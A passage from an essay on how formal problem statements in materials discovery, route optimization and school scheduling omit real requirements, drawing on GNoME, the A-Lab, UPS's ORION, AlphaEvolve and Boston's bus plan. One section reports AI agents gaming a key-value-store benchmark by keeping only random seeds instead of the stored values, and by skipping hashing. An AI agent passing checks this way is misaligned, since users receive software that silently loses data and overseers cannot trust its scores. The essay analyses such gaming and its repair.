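Half the atoms would then be in pure A and half in AB, for an average of −200 meV. A₃B is unstable by 50 meV if DFT gives it an energy of −150 meV, and stable by 30 meV if DFT gives −230 meV. On a graph of energy against the proportion of B, the convex hull is the curve formed by straight lines between neighbouring stable substances, and all other substances lie above it.

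Whether a crystal is on the hull depends on which competing crystals people have considered. A compound A₂B at −275 meV is more stable than a mixture of A and AB with the same overall composition, which has −267 meV. But if someone discovers an A₃B crystal at −230 meV, a mixture of A₃B and AB reaches −287 meV, and A₂B is no longer stable.

Once the DFT program and the list of competing phases are fixed, anyone can check an answer by rerunning the calculation. The calculation normally assumes a temperature of absolute zero and a perfectly ordered crystal, in which every site holds a known element.

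### GNoME's 381,000 crystals

*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes GNoME, a set of neural networks from Google DeepMind that estimate a crystal's energy. Over six rounds, the team checked the most promising candidates with DFT and retrained the networks on the results. This produced 2.2 million structures that were stable against the crystals already in the databases. When the new structures were also compared with one another, 381,000 remained on the updated hull. The number of crystals calculated to be stable rose from 48,000 to 421,000.

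Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures. This is good evidence that the method finds real crystals, but it doesn't give a success rate, because nobody had tried to make most of the others.

In *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, DeepMind's announcement of GNoME, Merchant and Cubuk (2023) wrote of "380,000 stable materials that could power future technologies". Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, objected to the word "materials". They argued that a compound becomes a material when it has shown some use, and that GNoME had therefore produced a list of proposed compounds. They found "scant evidence" of entries that were at once new, credible and useful.

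More than 41,000 entries, about 11% of the list of predicted crystals, contain highly radioactive elements. One of these is actinium, and a ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of it. The formal question left out a practical requirement that a simple filter would add.

Calculations at absolute zero leave out the way disorder lowers a crystal's free energy, and this gap was harder to fix. Many entries put nearly identical elements on separate sites, though in a real crystal they would probably share sites at random. When two elements share a site in equal amounts, the free energy falls by up to kT ln 2 per shared site, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At 1,000 °C this is about 76 meV. If half the atoms are on such sites, the free energy falls by up to 38 meV per atom, which is more than the margin by which many predicted crystals are stable.

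Cheetham and Seshadri picked ten entries at random and found a known counterpart for each, usually with higher symmetry. Ten is a small sample, but low symmetry is unusually common across the whole list. Its four most common symmetry types, which cover about 34% of the entries, all lack a centre of symmetry. In the main database of known crystals, only one of the 24 most common types lacks one, and it accounts for 1% of structures. Cheetham and Seshadri still considered the overall compositions credible and the approach sound.

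### The dispute over the A-Lab

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues at Berkeley published *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (2023) on the same day as the GNoME paper. It describes the A-Lab, where robots try to make predicted compounds by mixing and heating powders, then measure how the product scatters X-rays. The pattern of peaks depends on how the atoms are arranged, and software checks whether it matches the target. The original version of the paper reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

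Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, reviewed the X-ray data and concluded that none of the compounds were new. They found problems with 35 of the 36 products that the A-Lab group had classed as full successes. In 24 cases there was no evidence of the predicted ordering, and chemists already knew a disordered version of the compound. In 18 cases, some of them among the 24, the fit to the data was very poor.

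If magnesium and nickel occupied separate sites in Mg₃NiO₄, for example, as predicted, its diffraction pattern would have an extra peak at about 21 degrees. The measured pattern lacks that peak, and the spacing of the atoms matches that expected of an ordinary mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide. Five other products were probably known relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment whose variants date back to ancient Egypt.

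In January 2026, the A-Lab group published a correction that changed "novel materials" in the paper's title to "inorganic materials" (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2026, *Author Correction*). They write that they had meant "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". After rechecking the X-ray data by hand, they stand by 36 of 40 reported successes and call the other four inconclusive. They also removed one target that had been in the training data by mistake, which leaves 36 successes from 57 targets. The corrected paper counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success.

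Leeman and colleagues were right about novelty. A robot that can make a compound close to the one requested is still useful, but people had read the paper about it as a claim about discovery. The group that ran the robot had not clearly defined the requirement that a compound be "new". Its evaluation also had a gap, since the software accepted products that the X-ray data could not confirm.

### MatterGen's stiff oxide

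A generative model can start from a desired property instead of a composition. In *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025) used Microsoft's MatterGen to generate 8,192 candidate crystals for each of four target values of bulk modulus, a measure of how strongly a solid resists compression. Filters for novelty, stability and other properties left 75 candidates. Experts chose four of these to make, and one formed. Its target bulk modulus was 200 gigapascals (GPa), DFT predicted 222 GPa for the ordered crystal, and the measured value was within 20% of the target.

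The product was a disordered version of the predicted crystal, TaCr₂O₆. *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* identifies it as a known tantalum chromium oxide that chemists had described in 1971 and that was in MatterGen's training data.

Someone who only wanted a stiff oxide has lost little, because the sample is about as stiff as requested. But a search of known compounds might have found it with much less effort. The example is also a weak test of whether MatterGen can design new materials, because it rests on one sample. *Diffusion–Model–Driven Discovery of Ferroelectrics for Photocurrent Applications*, a later study that used MatterGen, reports that it becomes unreliable when the repeating unit of a crystal has more than 20 atoms, and that such models do worse on types of material that are rare in the training data.

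### Thirty-four attempts in Florida

The best recent test comes from Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues at the University of Florida. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026), they tried to make 34 three-element compounds that large public databases list on or near the hull. They melted the elements together with an electric arc and kept some of the samples at 1,000 °C for a week. They counted an attempt as a success only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before.

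| What formed | Targets |
|---|---|
| The predicted stable structure | 6 |
| A slightly less stable arrangement at the same composition | 2 |
| A solid solution, in which elements share sites | 11 |
| Several separate substances | 11 |
| Something the team could not identify | 4 |

Three of the first eight were already in the literature. Three others, GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si, were entirely new, which is 9% of the 34. This figure may be slightly too low, because X-rays could not show whether three of the solid solutions had the predicted order. Iron and cobalt, for example, scatter X-rays almost identically. Some of the failures might also form by a method other than arc melting.

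Di Gianluca and colleagues then looked for features that the successes shared. Eleven of the 34 targets had a low predicted chance of disorder, lay below the hull in one of the databases, and had a structure that would not distort spontaneously when its atoms vibrate. Eight of these eleven formed, and none of the other 23 did. Selecting targets by these three features would have raised the success rate from 8 in 34 to 8 in 11, but the team derived the rule from the same 34 results, so it will probably do less well on new targets.

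Earlier tests had very different success rates. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite one group that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds from a well-understood chemical family, and another that tried to make 15 sulfides and selenides and made none of them. In the successful study, the six compounds that came out pure were predicted to be stable by at least 130 meV per atom, about five times the typical margin among the eight that formed in Florida. This supports the conditional view, because predictions were most reliable where chemists had relevant experience and the margin was larger than the likely errors.

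### Small errors near a sharp line

Matbench Discovery, a benchmark that Janosh Riebesell and colleagues published in 2025, tests how well machine-learning models pick out stable crystals. They found that a model can have a small average energy error and still make many false predictions of stability, because so many candidates lie close to the hull, the energy boundary between stable and unstable crystals.

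An invented list of 10,000 candidates shows how this happens. On this list, 500 crystals are stable by 5 meV per atom, 2,000 lie 10 meV above the hull and the other 7,500 lie 200 meV above it. A model with normally distributed errors averaging 11 meV, the figure Merchant and colleagues give for GNoME, will correctly label about 320 of the 500 as stable, but also about 470 of the 2,000. About three in five of the crystals it labels stable will therefore be unstable. Better estimates for the 7,500 would reduce the average error without removing any of these mistakes.

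GNoME's developers caught most such mistakes by running DFT on the candidates, and more than 80% of the final candidates passed. But DFT's own formation energies, which compare a compound with its pure elements, can be wrong by about 100 meV per atom. The hull calculation compares a crystal mostly with chemically similar materials, so part of this error cancels, though how much depends on the chemistry. A search for the lowest energies also tends to pick crystals whose errors make them look more stable than they are, as also happens with docking scores.

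*Chemistry-resolved disagreement between Materials Project-compatible PBE(+U) and r2SCAN stability verdicts* (Aduru, 2026) compared two versions of DFT on 139,541 GNoME crystals. The versions disagreed on whether the crystal was stable in about 13% of cases. They disagreed on 4% of one group of four-element metallic compounds and 31% of a group of oxides containing metals such as iron and nickel. Aduru stresses that the comparison does not show which version is right. In the Florida study, 14 of the 31 targets that appeared in more than one database were listed as stable in one and unstable in another.

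### Superconductors under pressure

The strongest case for computed crystals comes from superconductors, which carry current without resistance below a critical temperature. Some hydrogen-rich compounds have very high critical temperatures under enormous pressure, and researchers calculated several of these temperatures before anyone measured them.

| Compound | Predicted critical temperature | Measured critical temperature |
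|---|---|---|
| H₃S | 191–204 K at 200 GPa (2014) | 203 K at about 155 GPa (2015) |
| CaH₆ | 220–235 K at 150 GPa (2012) | 215 K at about 170 GPa (2022) |
| LaH₁₀ | 274–286 K at 210 GPa (2017) | 250 K at about 170 GPa (2019) |

These matches are impressive because the record for superconductors at ordinary pressure had stalled at about 135 K in the 1990s. The table lists only successes, though, and nobody has made most of the predicted hydrides. The first success was also partly an accident. Mikhail Eremets's group in Mainz had compressed hydrogen sulfide (H₂S), which another team had predicted would superconduct at about 80 K. Under pressure it broke down and formed H₃S, for which Chinese researchers had just predicted a much higher temperature.

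These compounds probably suit the method well because they contain only hydrogen and one other element, which leaves little room for the kind of disorder that spoiled many of the Florida predictions.

However, 170 GPa is about 1.7 million times atmospheric pressure, more than at the top of the Earth's core. The samples are specks between the tips of two diamonds, and their superconducting structure breaks down long before the pressure returns to normal. Most of the value survived if the original problem was to find out whether anything superconducts near room temperature, but almost none has so far if it was to build a better power cable. Researchers can easily restrict a search to ordinary pressure, but it will then return different compounds.

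### Recipes, price and wear

Calculating whether a crystal is on the convex hull doesn't show how to make it. Szymanski and colleagues found no clear link between a compound's computed stability and whether the A-Lab could make it, and only 30% of the 353 recipes they tried produced their target. Slow reactions accounted for 11 of the 17 targets they failed to make.

Researchers have begun to formalize this part. The A-Lab's planning program uses computed energies to avoid intermediate products that leave little energy to drive the last step. For CaFe₂P₂O₉, the first route left only 8 meV per atom. The program found a route that left 77, and the yield rose by about 70%. (This was the only one of the 36 full successes in which Leeman and colleagues found none of their four types of error.)

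Researchers are also starting to include disorder in the question. The Florida group used a model that estimates the chance of disorder from composition alone, and none of the 14 targets to which it gave a more than 50% chance of disorder formed as predicted. The model cannot predict which elements will share a site. More complete calculations at realistic temperatures exist, but they are not yet practical for all of chemistry.

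Cost is easy to include roughly, using the prices of the elements. The Florida group did not do this, and two of its three new compounds are about 90% platinum by weight.

Durability is harder to screen for. The A-Lab group excluded targets predicted to react with air or water, but a battery material also has to withstand the voltage and contact with the battery's other materials. Merchant and colleagues list 528 promising lithium conductors among GNoME's crystals. Cheetham and Seshadri reply that the proposed conductors contain ions, such as iodide and telluride, that let lithium move easily but tend to break down at a battery's voltages.

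A good experiment would start with a goal like a better battery electrolyte. One team would choose its targets from the hull databases, using filters fixed in advance. Another would choose targets by chemical judgment, with the same budget and synthesis methods. Both would report every failure and test their best compounds in working cells for a year. The best electrolyte from either team could then stand in for the best possible one, which nobody would know. Suppose today's electrolyte scores 10 on an agreed measure of performance, the database team reaches 12 and the other team reaches 15. The database team would have achieved 2 points of a possible 5-point improvement, so the surviving share would be at most 2/5. It would be lower if a still better compound exists, as it may.

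## Optimization practice: what the objective and constraints leave out

Companies have been turning planning problems into formal questions since the 1940s, when mathematicians began using linear programming to plan supplies and production. The benefits are often lower fuel and running costs, which people can measure sooner than the benefits of a new drug or material.

An optimization model has three parts. The decision variables are the quantities the solver may choose, the objective is a number to minimize or maximize, and the constraints are conditions that any acceptable answer must meet.

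### A van with three stops

Suppose a van has to leave a depot, visit a shop, a clinic and a farm, and return. The driving times in minutes are the same in both directions:

| | Shop | Clinic | Farm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Shop | | 25 | 28 |
| Clinic | | | 15 |

The decision variable xᵢⱼ is 1 if the van drives directly from place i to place j, and 0 otherwise. With tᵢⱼ for the driving time, the objective is to minimize

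Σ tᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ

A first attempt at the constraints might require only that the van arrive at each place once and leave it once. The best answer then takes 50 minutes, but the van can't follow it because it consists of two separate loops, one between the depot and the shop and another between the clinic and the farm. So the modeller adds a constraint that all the stops belong to one loop. The best answer is now depot, shop, clinic, farm, depot, which takes 70 minutes.

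But suppose the clinic needs a medicine that spoils 30 minutes after leaving the depot. On the 70-minute loop, the van reaches the clinic after 35 minutes in either direction, so the medicine arrives spoiled. The fastest route that meets the deadline visits the clinic first and takes 83 minutes.

No loop takes less than 70 minutes, as the solver found, so a stronger solver would have given the same answer. Anyone can see that something is wrong with the 50-minute answer, but only someone who knows about the medicine would object to the 70-minute one.

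### Tiny errors in the data

Even when no constraint is missing, the numbers in a model may be slightly wrong. The solver treats them as exact, and an optimal solution is usually at the limit of several constraints. In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) tested how much such errors matter in 90 problems from NETLIB, a public collection of linear programs. In a linear program, the objective and constraints are built from sums of variables multiplied by fixed coefficients.

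They assumed that coefficients like −8.598819 came from measurements and changed them at random by up to 0.01%. In 13 of the 90 problems, the "optimal" solution then violated at least one constraint by more than 50% of its stated limit. This can happen when large quantities nearly cancel. If a plan must have 100 units left after using 999,900 of 1,000,000, an error of 0.01% in the larger number can eliminate all 100.

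Robust optimization deals with this by requiring the solution to work for every value of the data within a stated range. Suppose a constraint is Σ aⱼxⱼ ≤ b, and each coefficient aⱼ may be wrong by a fraction ε. The robust version is

Σ aⱼxⱼ + ε Σ |aⱼxⱼ| ≤ b

The extra term equals the most damage the errors could do together. The problem can still be written as a linear program, so it remains easy to solve. *Robust optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2002) reports that protecting the NETLIB solutions against errors of 0.1%, ten times as large as the errors that had broken 13 of them, never worsened the objective by more than 1%.

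In other problems, protecting against errors can worsen the result on paper by more. One of Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's examples is an antenna made of 40 rings, where the designer chooses how strongly to weight each ring's signal. The antenna should have a sensitivity between 0.9 and 1 in the wanted directions and as little as possible in most others. The ordinary optimal design keeps the unwanted sensitivity down to 0.018 on paper, but when they simulated 100 antennas whose weights were off by up to 0.1%, the unwanted sensitivity was between 97 and 536. A robust design has an unwanted sensitivity of 0.065 on paper, more than three times that of the ordinary design, but it stayed below 0.066 with the same errors.

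Someone still has to decide how large the errors might be, and the method protects only against errors in numbers the model contains. A robust version of the van's route could allow for slow traffic but would still not account for the medicine.

### Leaving out something people value

An objective can also omit something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about when such an omission does serious harm.

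In their model, the world has L attributes, and a person's utility U increases with each of them. A machine maximizes a proxy that depends on only some of these attributes. The possible states s of the world are those with C(s) ≤ 0, where C also increases with each attribute, so beyond some point the machine can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value.

If the machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the machine could lower it a little and use the room this creates to raise an attribute that counts towards its score.

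That outcome isn't always bad, so the main theorem gives conditions under which it is. Consider the set of possible states in which the person's utility is at least u:

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

Suppose this set is closed and bounded for every u, which roughly means that a big enough change in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Then, for any level of utility, optimizing any incomplete proxy will eventually bring the person down to that level or below if the floor of a missing attribute is low enough.

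A delivery company might care about fuel economy, punctuality, road safety and how easily drivers can find parcels in the van. Suppose its utility is the sum of four scores, none of which can be negative, and, as in an example from the paper, the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. The company starts with scores of 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and asks a machine to maximize only fuel economy and punctuality. If the machine shifts effort evenly, the total rises to 20 when all four scores are 5. It then falls to about 14.1, below where it started, when fuel economy and punctuality reach 7.07 and the other two scores reach zero. The loss is small here because no score can fall below zero, whereas the paper's theorem is about cases where the omitted attributes can fall much further.

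The theorem does not apply in several common situations:

- The search stops early, as it would if the company halted at a total of 20.
- The machine cannot affect the missing attributes, or they cannot fall far enough to matter.
- The missing attribute improves along with the proxy. A shorter route usually reduces emissions even if the objective doesn't mention them.
- People would accept unlimited losses of one attribute in return for proportionate gains in another, so the set above is not bounded.

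People can also change the proxy as they go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that utility keeps rising if the machine takes small steps without wasting resources and the person updates the proxy to cover whatever currently matters most relative to the resources it requires. They see this as a reason to design objectives interactively. People can still do this with a solver confined to formal questions by revising the question after each answer, but they have to notice the damage before it becomes irreversible.

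### The store that did not store

A solver can exploit an omission, as happened with the key-value store that became six times as fast without keeping the values its users stored. *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) describes the case more fully. In the paper, AI agents write a complete store to fit three "spec cards", which describe the requirements, the hardware and the expected workload.

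After about 12 rounds without progress, the speed jumped. A reviewer read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that was supposed to look up values. The program was keeping only a 16-byte seed for each key, which made the data small enough to fit in memory. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues recommend putting hidden randomness in the values and checking that the data survive a restart.

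In another test, the keys happened to be closely packed whole numbers. The agent used each key directly as a position in memory and skipped hashing, the usual step that spreads arbitrary keys across the available positions. With most real keys, the program would silently return wrong results. Liu and colleagues point out that the shortcut would be legitimate if users had such keys and this was stated on the workload card, so whether the program counts as cheating depends on one line of the environment model.

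Omissions can also cause harm without improving the score. When a card specified a memory budget of 8 GB, the agent built a store that used all 8 GB while idle and crashed within 30 seconds of starting the test. The person who wrote the card had assumed that any reasonable design would leave some memory free. Once the card explicitly required spare memory, the agent left about 15% free.

The researchers added an AI auditor that periodically checks the code for such tricks and writes new tests to block them. The resulting stores beat the best existing system on all 18 specifications, by up to 4.6 times, at a median cost of $63 each. Much of the value therefore survived the repairs, at least on benchmarks. The new tests rule out only known tricks, and real users may still find others.

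### UPS's unusable routes

UPS spent years finding constraints it had overlooked in optimizing its delivery routes. *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017) describes the development of ORION, the system that now chooses the order of stops for the company's 55,000 American drivers. A typical driver has 140 to 160 stops a day.

The first version looked for a cheap route that met every delivery deadline. A team tested its routes by driving them in a car and, after several months, concluded that drivers couldn't use them. Managers gave the project 12 months to prove itself or close.

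The routes changed too much from day to day and didn't match how workers had loaded the van, so drivers would have wasted time looking for parcels. They sent drivers to businesses late in the day, although those customers expected a morning delivery and an afternoon pickup. They also didn't account for things drivers knew from experience, such as when to avoid a school. UPS had been delivering parcels for about a century but had few written rules for what made a route good. The maps were also wrong in places, so there was a model gap as well as a requirement gap.

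The team spent months working out routes by hand before they found a solution. UPS already had a "base route" for each area, a standard path that planners had designed to avoid traffic and serve businesses early. The new version used delivery records to set an earliest and latest position for each customer in the day's order. Its objective was roughly

travel cost + waiting cost + lateness penalty + penalty for leaving the usual order

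The team also increased the penalties for left turns and for zigzagging across busy streets, to make accidents less likely. By October 2007, the new version was good enough to convince a vice president, who rode along on a simulated route.

Krentsel and colleagues list an existing implementation as one of the conditions for narrower gaps, and UPS had one in the base route. This route contained many preferences that nobody had managed to write down, and the solver could still depart from it when the savings were large enough. UPS also had managers with the authority to settle arguments about what a good route was. Such authority is often missing in public policy.

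Building an accurate model of the routes took far more labour than solving it. Commercial maps were not accurate enough, so UPS corrected them with satellite positioning data from its vans and drivers' handheld computers. ORION's computers can optimize 30,000 routes a minute, but preparing each route took an average of six working days. For 55,000 routes, that is 330,000 days, or about 1,300 years of full-time work.

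ORION cost $295 million to develop and deploy, and had saved $320 million by the end of 2015. UPS expected it to save $300 million to $400 million a year once every driver used it, by cutting 100 million miles of driving. A finance group outside the project estimated and verified the benefits, which makes these figures more credible than most companies' claims about their own software.

Nobody knows how much a perfect system would save, so the share of real-world value that survives is uncertain. Holland and colleagues admit that some drivers still find better routes than ORION. Drivers may also change the computed order when they see an improvement, according to Transport Topics' *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs*. Levis told the magazine that drivers "can do some things that ORION can't do", so some of the benefit probably comes from their corrections.

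### Models written by AI

AI systems can now write optimization models from English descriptions. Most benchmarks of this ability give the AI a written problem, run its model through a solver, and compare the optimal value with a reference answer. In 2025, leading systems solved nearly all of the simplest textbook problems, but often fewer than half of those in IndustryOR, a set meant to resemble industrial cases.

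Some of those failures came from errors in the benchmark. In *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (2025), Xiao and colleagues checked several popular benchmarks and found errors in more than half of the IndustryOR problems. Microsoft's OptiMind project, also from 2025, corrected faulty training examples and gave AI models lists of the mistakes people commonly make with each type of problem. These changes, together with feedback from a solver, raised accuracy by an average of 14 percentage points. Much of the difficulty therefore came from fairly ordinary mistakes, which newer models should make less often.

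Comparing optimal values can also hide a missing constraint. If the medicine for the clinic lasted 40 minutes instead of 30, the correct answer would be the 70-minute loop. A model that left out the deadline would give the same answer and pass the check. It would fail only when someone reused it with a shorter deadline or slower traffic.

More importantly, a benchmark problem normally states everything needed to solve it, but UPS's first team could not have given an AI a complete description because they didn't yet know what was missing. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using Google's AlphaEvolve for research, similarly found that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead the system to valid solutions. Better translation would have saved them some time, but most of what they needed had not been written down.

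### AlphaEvolve in Google's data centres

AlphaEvolve has been most useful where engineers already had a working program to improve. A person gives it a starting program and an evaluator, and AI models then propose changes. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that only correct, high-ranking programs go back into the pool for further changes. When it announced the system, Google DeepMind (2025) recommended it for fields where people can measure progress clearly and systematically.

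One of AlphaEvolve's first large successes was a rule for Borg, the software that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve developed the rule in a simulator built from past workloads, and that Google then deployed it across its whole fleet. According to Google Cloud, the rule continuously recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. In a fleet of a million machines, that would be the capacity of 7,000 machines.

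Several things kept the gaps small. AlphaEvolve changed only the rule for ranking machines, so the rest of Borg still enforced its requirements without anyone having to restate them. The simulated conditions were also realistic. *Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression* (2025) describes a replica of Borg that loads saved states of real clusters, runs the scheduling algorithm on them and calculates how much work the machines would do. Finally, Google could measure the rule's effect on live machines after deployment. Such evidence is still rare. Of five comparable systems discussed together in *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure*, only AlphaEvolve is reported to have been used in production.

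AlphaEvolve also sped up a matrix multiplication kernel, a small program that runs constantly during the training of Google's Gemini models. AlphaEvolve improved the rule for cutting the matrices into blocks that the chip can handle efficiently. The choice of blocks doesn't change the product, apart from rounding, so engineers can check the new kernel's output against the old one's and time both. Here the score is very close to what engineers want, unlike the proxy cost for chip layouts. The kernel became 23% faster, but Gemini's training time fell by only 1%, which implies that the kernel accounted for roughly a twentieth of that time.

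Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system cut the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage by 20%. In two days it also found better rules for deciding what to keep in a cache, which had previously taken people months. FM Logistic used it to make routes 10.4% more efficient than its previous, heavily optimized ones. This saves just over 15,000 kilometres a year, which suggests that the routes totalled only about 150,000 kilometres. Google DeepMind chose which successes to report, so they show that much of the value can survive but not how often it does.

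### The exponent of matrix multiplication

Researchers have also studied how fast matrix multiplication can possibly be, but the answer had much less immediate practical value than a better kernel.

The standard method multiplies two n-by-n matrices with about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to blocks of a larger matrix takes about n^2.81 steps. Researchers have since lowered the exponent further by finding ways to use fewer multiplications (Quanta Magazine, *New breakthrough brings matrix multiplication closer to ideal*, 2024). The exponent cannot go below 2, because just writing down the answer takes n² steps.

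On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a 111-page paper that claims to prove that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that a computer has checked part of the proof. If the proof holds, anyone who wanted to know the exponent has all they wanted, and the search for a method with a lower exponent is over.

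But an exponent describes only how the work grows as matrices get very large. Suppose a new method takes c · n^2.25 steps and the standard one takes n³. The new method is faster only when

n > c^(4/3)

If c is 1,000, the matrices need more than 10,000 rows. If c is a million, they need more than 100 million rows, and each matrix has at least 10¹⁶ entries. The number of steps is also an imperfect measure of running time, because computers spend much of that time moving data, and AI chips are built to do standard multiplication very quickly.

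Older methods already had this problem. According to a post in *Asymptotically faster matrix-multiplication algorithms*, a Julia programming language forum discussion, matrices need a few thousand rows for a speedup of more than 10%, and about 10,000 or more for one above 20%. Weinstein wrote in *Will fast matrix multiplication ever be practical?* (May 2026) that the faster methods still struggled to beat conventional ones in everyday computing.

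Weinstein wrote before OpenAI's result, and the new method could be more practical than its predecessors. Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, gives a version that programmers can work from. They could use it to estimate c, then time the algorithm against today's best kernels on the matrices that AI companies multiply.

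## Policy: when people disagree about the objective

Public officials, unlike UPS's managers, answer to people who want incompatible things, so even a perfect solver may not settle the disagreement over what to optimize.

### Boston's school buses

In 2016 Boston's public schools spent $120 million taking nearly 30,000 students to about 230 schools, the law professor Ellen Goodman writes in The Regulatory Review. The cost per student was the second highest in the country. In 2017 the district held a contest for better methods, which a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won. *Optimizing schools' start time and bus routes* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) describes the method, which splits the task into two formal questions.

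In the routing question, the schools' start times are fixed. The program assigns students to stops and generates several sets of routes for each school, some with fewer buses and others with shorter rides. It then picks one set per school so that as many buses as possible can then serve another school.

The scheduling question lets the start times vary. If two schools need ten buses each and both start at 8:30, the district needs 20 buses. If one of them starts at 7:30, the same ten may be enough. Let a(s, t) be 1 if school s starts at time t, and 0 otherwise. Each school must get exactly one time, and the solver minimizes

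Σ c(s, t, s′, t′) · a(s, t) · a(s′, t′) + Σ p(s, t) · a(s, t)

The first sum runs over pairs of schools, and c estimates the cost of busing students to both schools at those times. The second sum adds a penalty p for times officials want to avoid, such as 7:30 for a high school.

The district adopted the new routes in the summer of 2017 and cut its bus fleet by 7%, according to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*. Bertsimas and colleagues put the saving at $5 million a year, about 4% of the transport budget. The district's estimate was $3 million to $5 million, though MuckRock's *After early detours, algorithmic bus routing heads for more schools* notes that the figure is hard to determine because enrolment and students' needs keep changing. Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses* (2019) reports that staff ran the program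 each summer and then altered the routes by hand during the year.

The routing question also had a model gap, because for years the district planned routes for every student with a place on a bus, including those who didn't ride. It began tracking riders systematically only in 2024, and the City of Boston's *Next Steps to Build on Boston Public Schools Transportation Progress Announcement* estimates that close to 1,000 students consistently weren't riding. Buses have also continued to run late. Dorchester Reporter's *LATE BUSES, LOST TIME* (2026) describes one that arrived after the morning bell more than 150 times last school year. Officials partly blamed staff shortages, breakdowns and snow, which better routes can't prevent.

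Better routes also solved only a small part of the budget problem. The Council of the Great City Schools' *Review of the Student Transportation Program of the Boston Public Schools* (2022) found that annual costs had risen by $24.2 million since 2018–19, about five times the saving from routing. It attributed the rise to the district's unusual contract with its bus company.

### The start times that families rejected

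The scheduling plan did very well on its stated goals. The share of secondary students starting after 8 a.m. would have risen from 27% to more than 94%, and the share of elementary students leaving after 4 p.m. would have fallen from 33% to 15%, according to Boston.com's *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017). Goodman writes that the plan could have saved up to $15 million a year. The School Committee approved it unanimously on 6 December 2017.

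But 84% of the city's 125 schools would have had new hours, and 17 elementary schools would have moved by two hours or more. The Henderson School would have started at 7:15 instead of 8:30, as WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) reports. Children who leave school at 1:55 need somewhere to go, and after-school care for two children at one YMCA already cost more than $700 a month. Nearly 9,000 people signed a petition. On 22 December the superintendent dropped the plan, admitting that it had "caused a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended", according to GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision to Change Start Times* (2017).

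Boston's officials had considered "minimizing overall change in the system" as a goal but ranked it below the others, while many families would have ranked it first. Goodman points out that equity was just as contested, since it could mean sharing out the unpopular early starts equally, sharing out the disruption equally, or giving the best times to those who need them most. Rittel and Webber would have called this a wicked problem, because each definition of equity already favours a different timetable.

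Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, first supported the protesters and later had doubts. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, he recalls seeing a photograph in which nearly all the protesting parents were white, although about 15% of the district's students were white. The old schedule had favoured wealthier and whiter schools, so some of the opposition came from people defending an advantage. That cannot fully explain the opposition, because the Boston NAACP also called the plan "shameful" and argued that parents of color were less likely to have jobs with flexible hours.

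The district had tried to find out what people wanted. Mission Hill Gazette's *BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community* (2018) mentions 18 months of outreach and 17 meetings. But families had discussed only general goals and could not adjust the model or compare timetables. A parent can support later starts for teenagers and still object when that means a 7:15 bell for a three-year-old.

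The routing savings survived, but the larger savings and the extra sleep did not. A stronger solver would not have rescued the plan, because nobody objected that it was suboptimal.

### A second attempt in San Francisco

Delarue and Martin later worked with Zhen Lian on start times for San Francisco's 133 public schools. According to UVA Darden, where Delarue teaches, they used a cruder estimate of bus costs, which let the program produce a schedule in tens of seconds instead of the 30 minutes it took in Boston. Officials could tick constraints in a spreadsheet, look at the resulting schedules and try again. They ended up with three start times and saved nearly $5.5 million a year.

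The model of the buses was less accurate than Boston's, but its answer was more useful because officials could revise the question after seeing the results. Delarue, Lian and Martin conclude in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* (2026) that reducing policymakers' dependence on researchers is key. Speed still mattered, because nobody would explore thousands of schedules if each took half an hour.

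A majority of the elementary school families and staff who answered a later survey approved of the changes, according to INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025). However, comparing San Francisco with Boston does not isolate the method's effect, because a new state law required later starts and San Francisco changed its hours as schools reopened after the pandemic, when many families had no current routine to disrupt.

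### Matching kidney donors

Many people who need a kidney have a relative or friend who would give one but is medically incompatible. In a kidney exchange, such pairs trade donors. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, give an example with three pairs:

| Pair | Patient's blood type | Donor's blood type |
|---|---|---|
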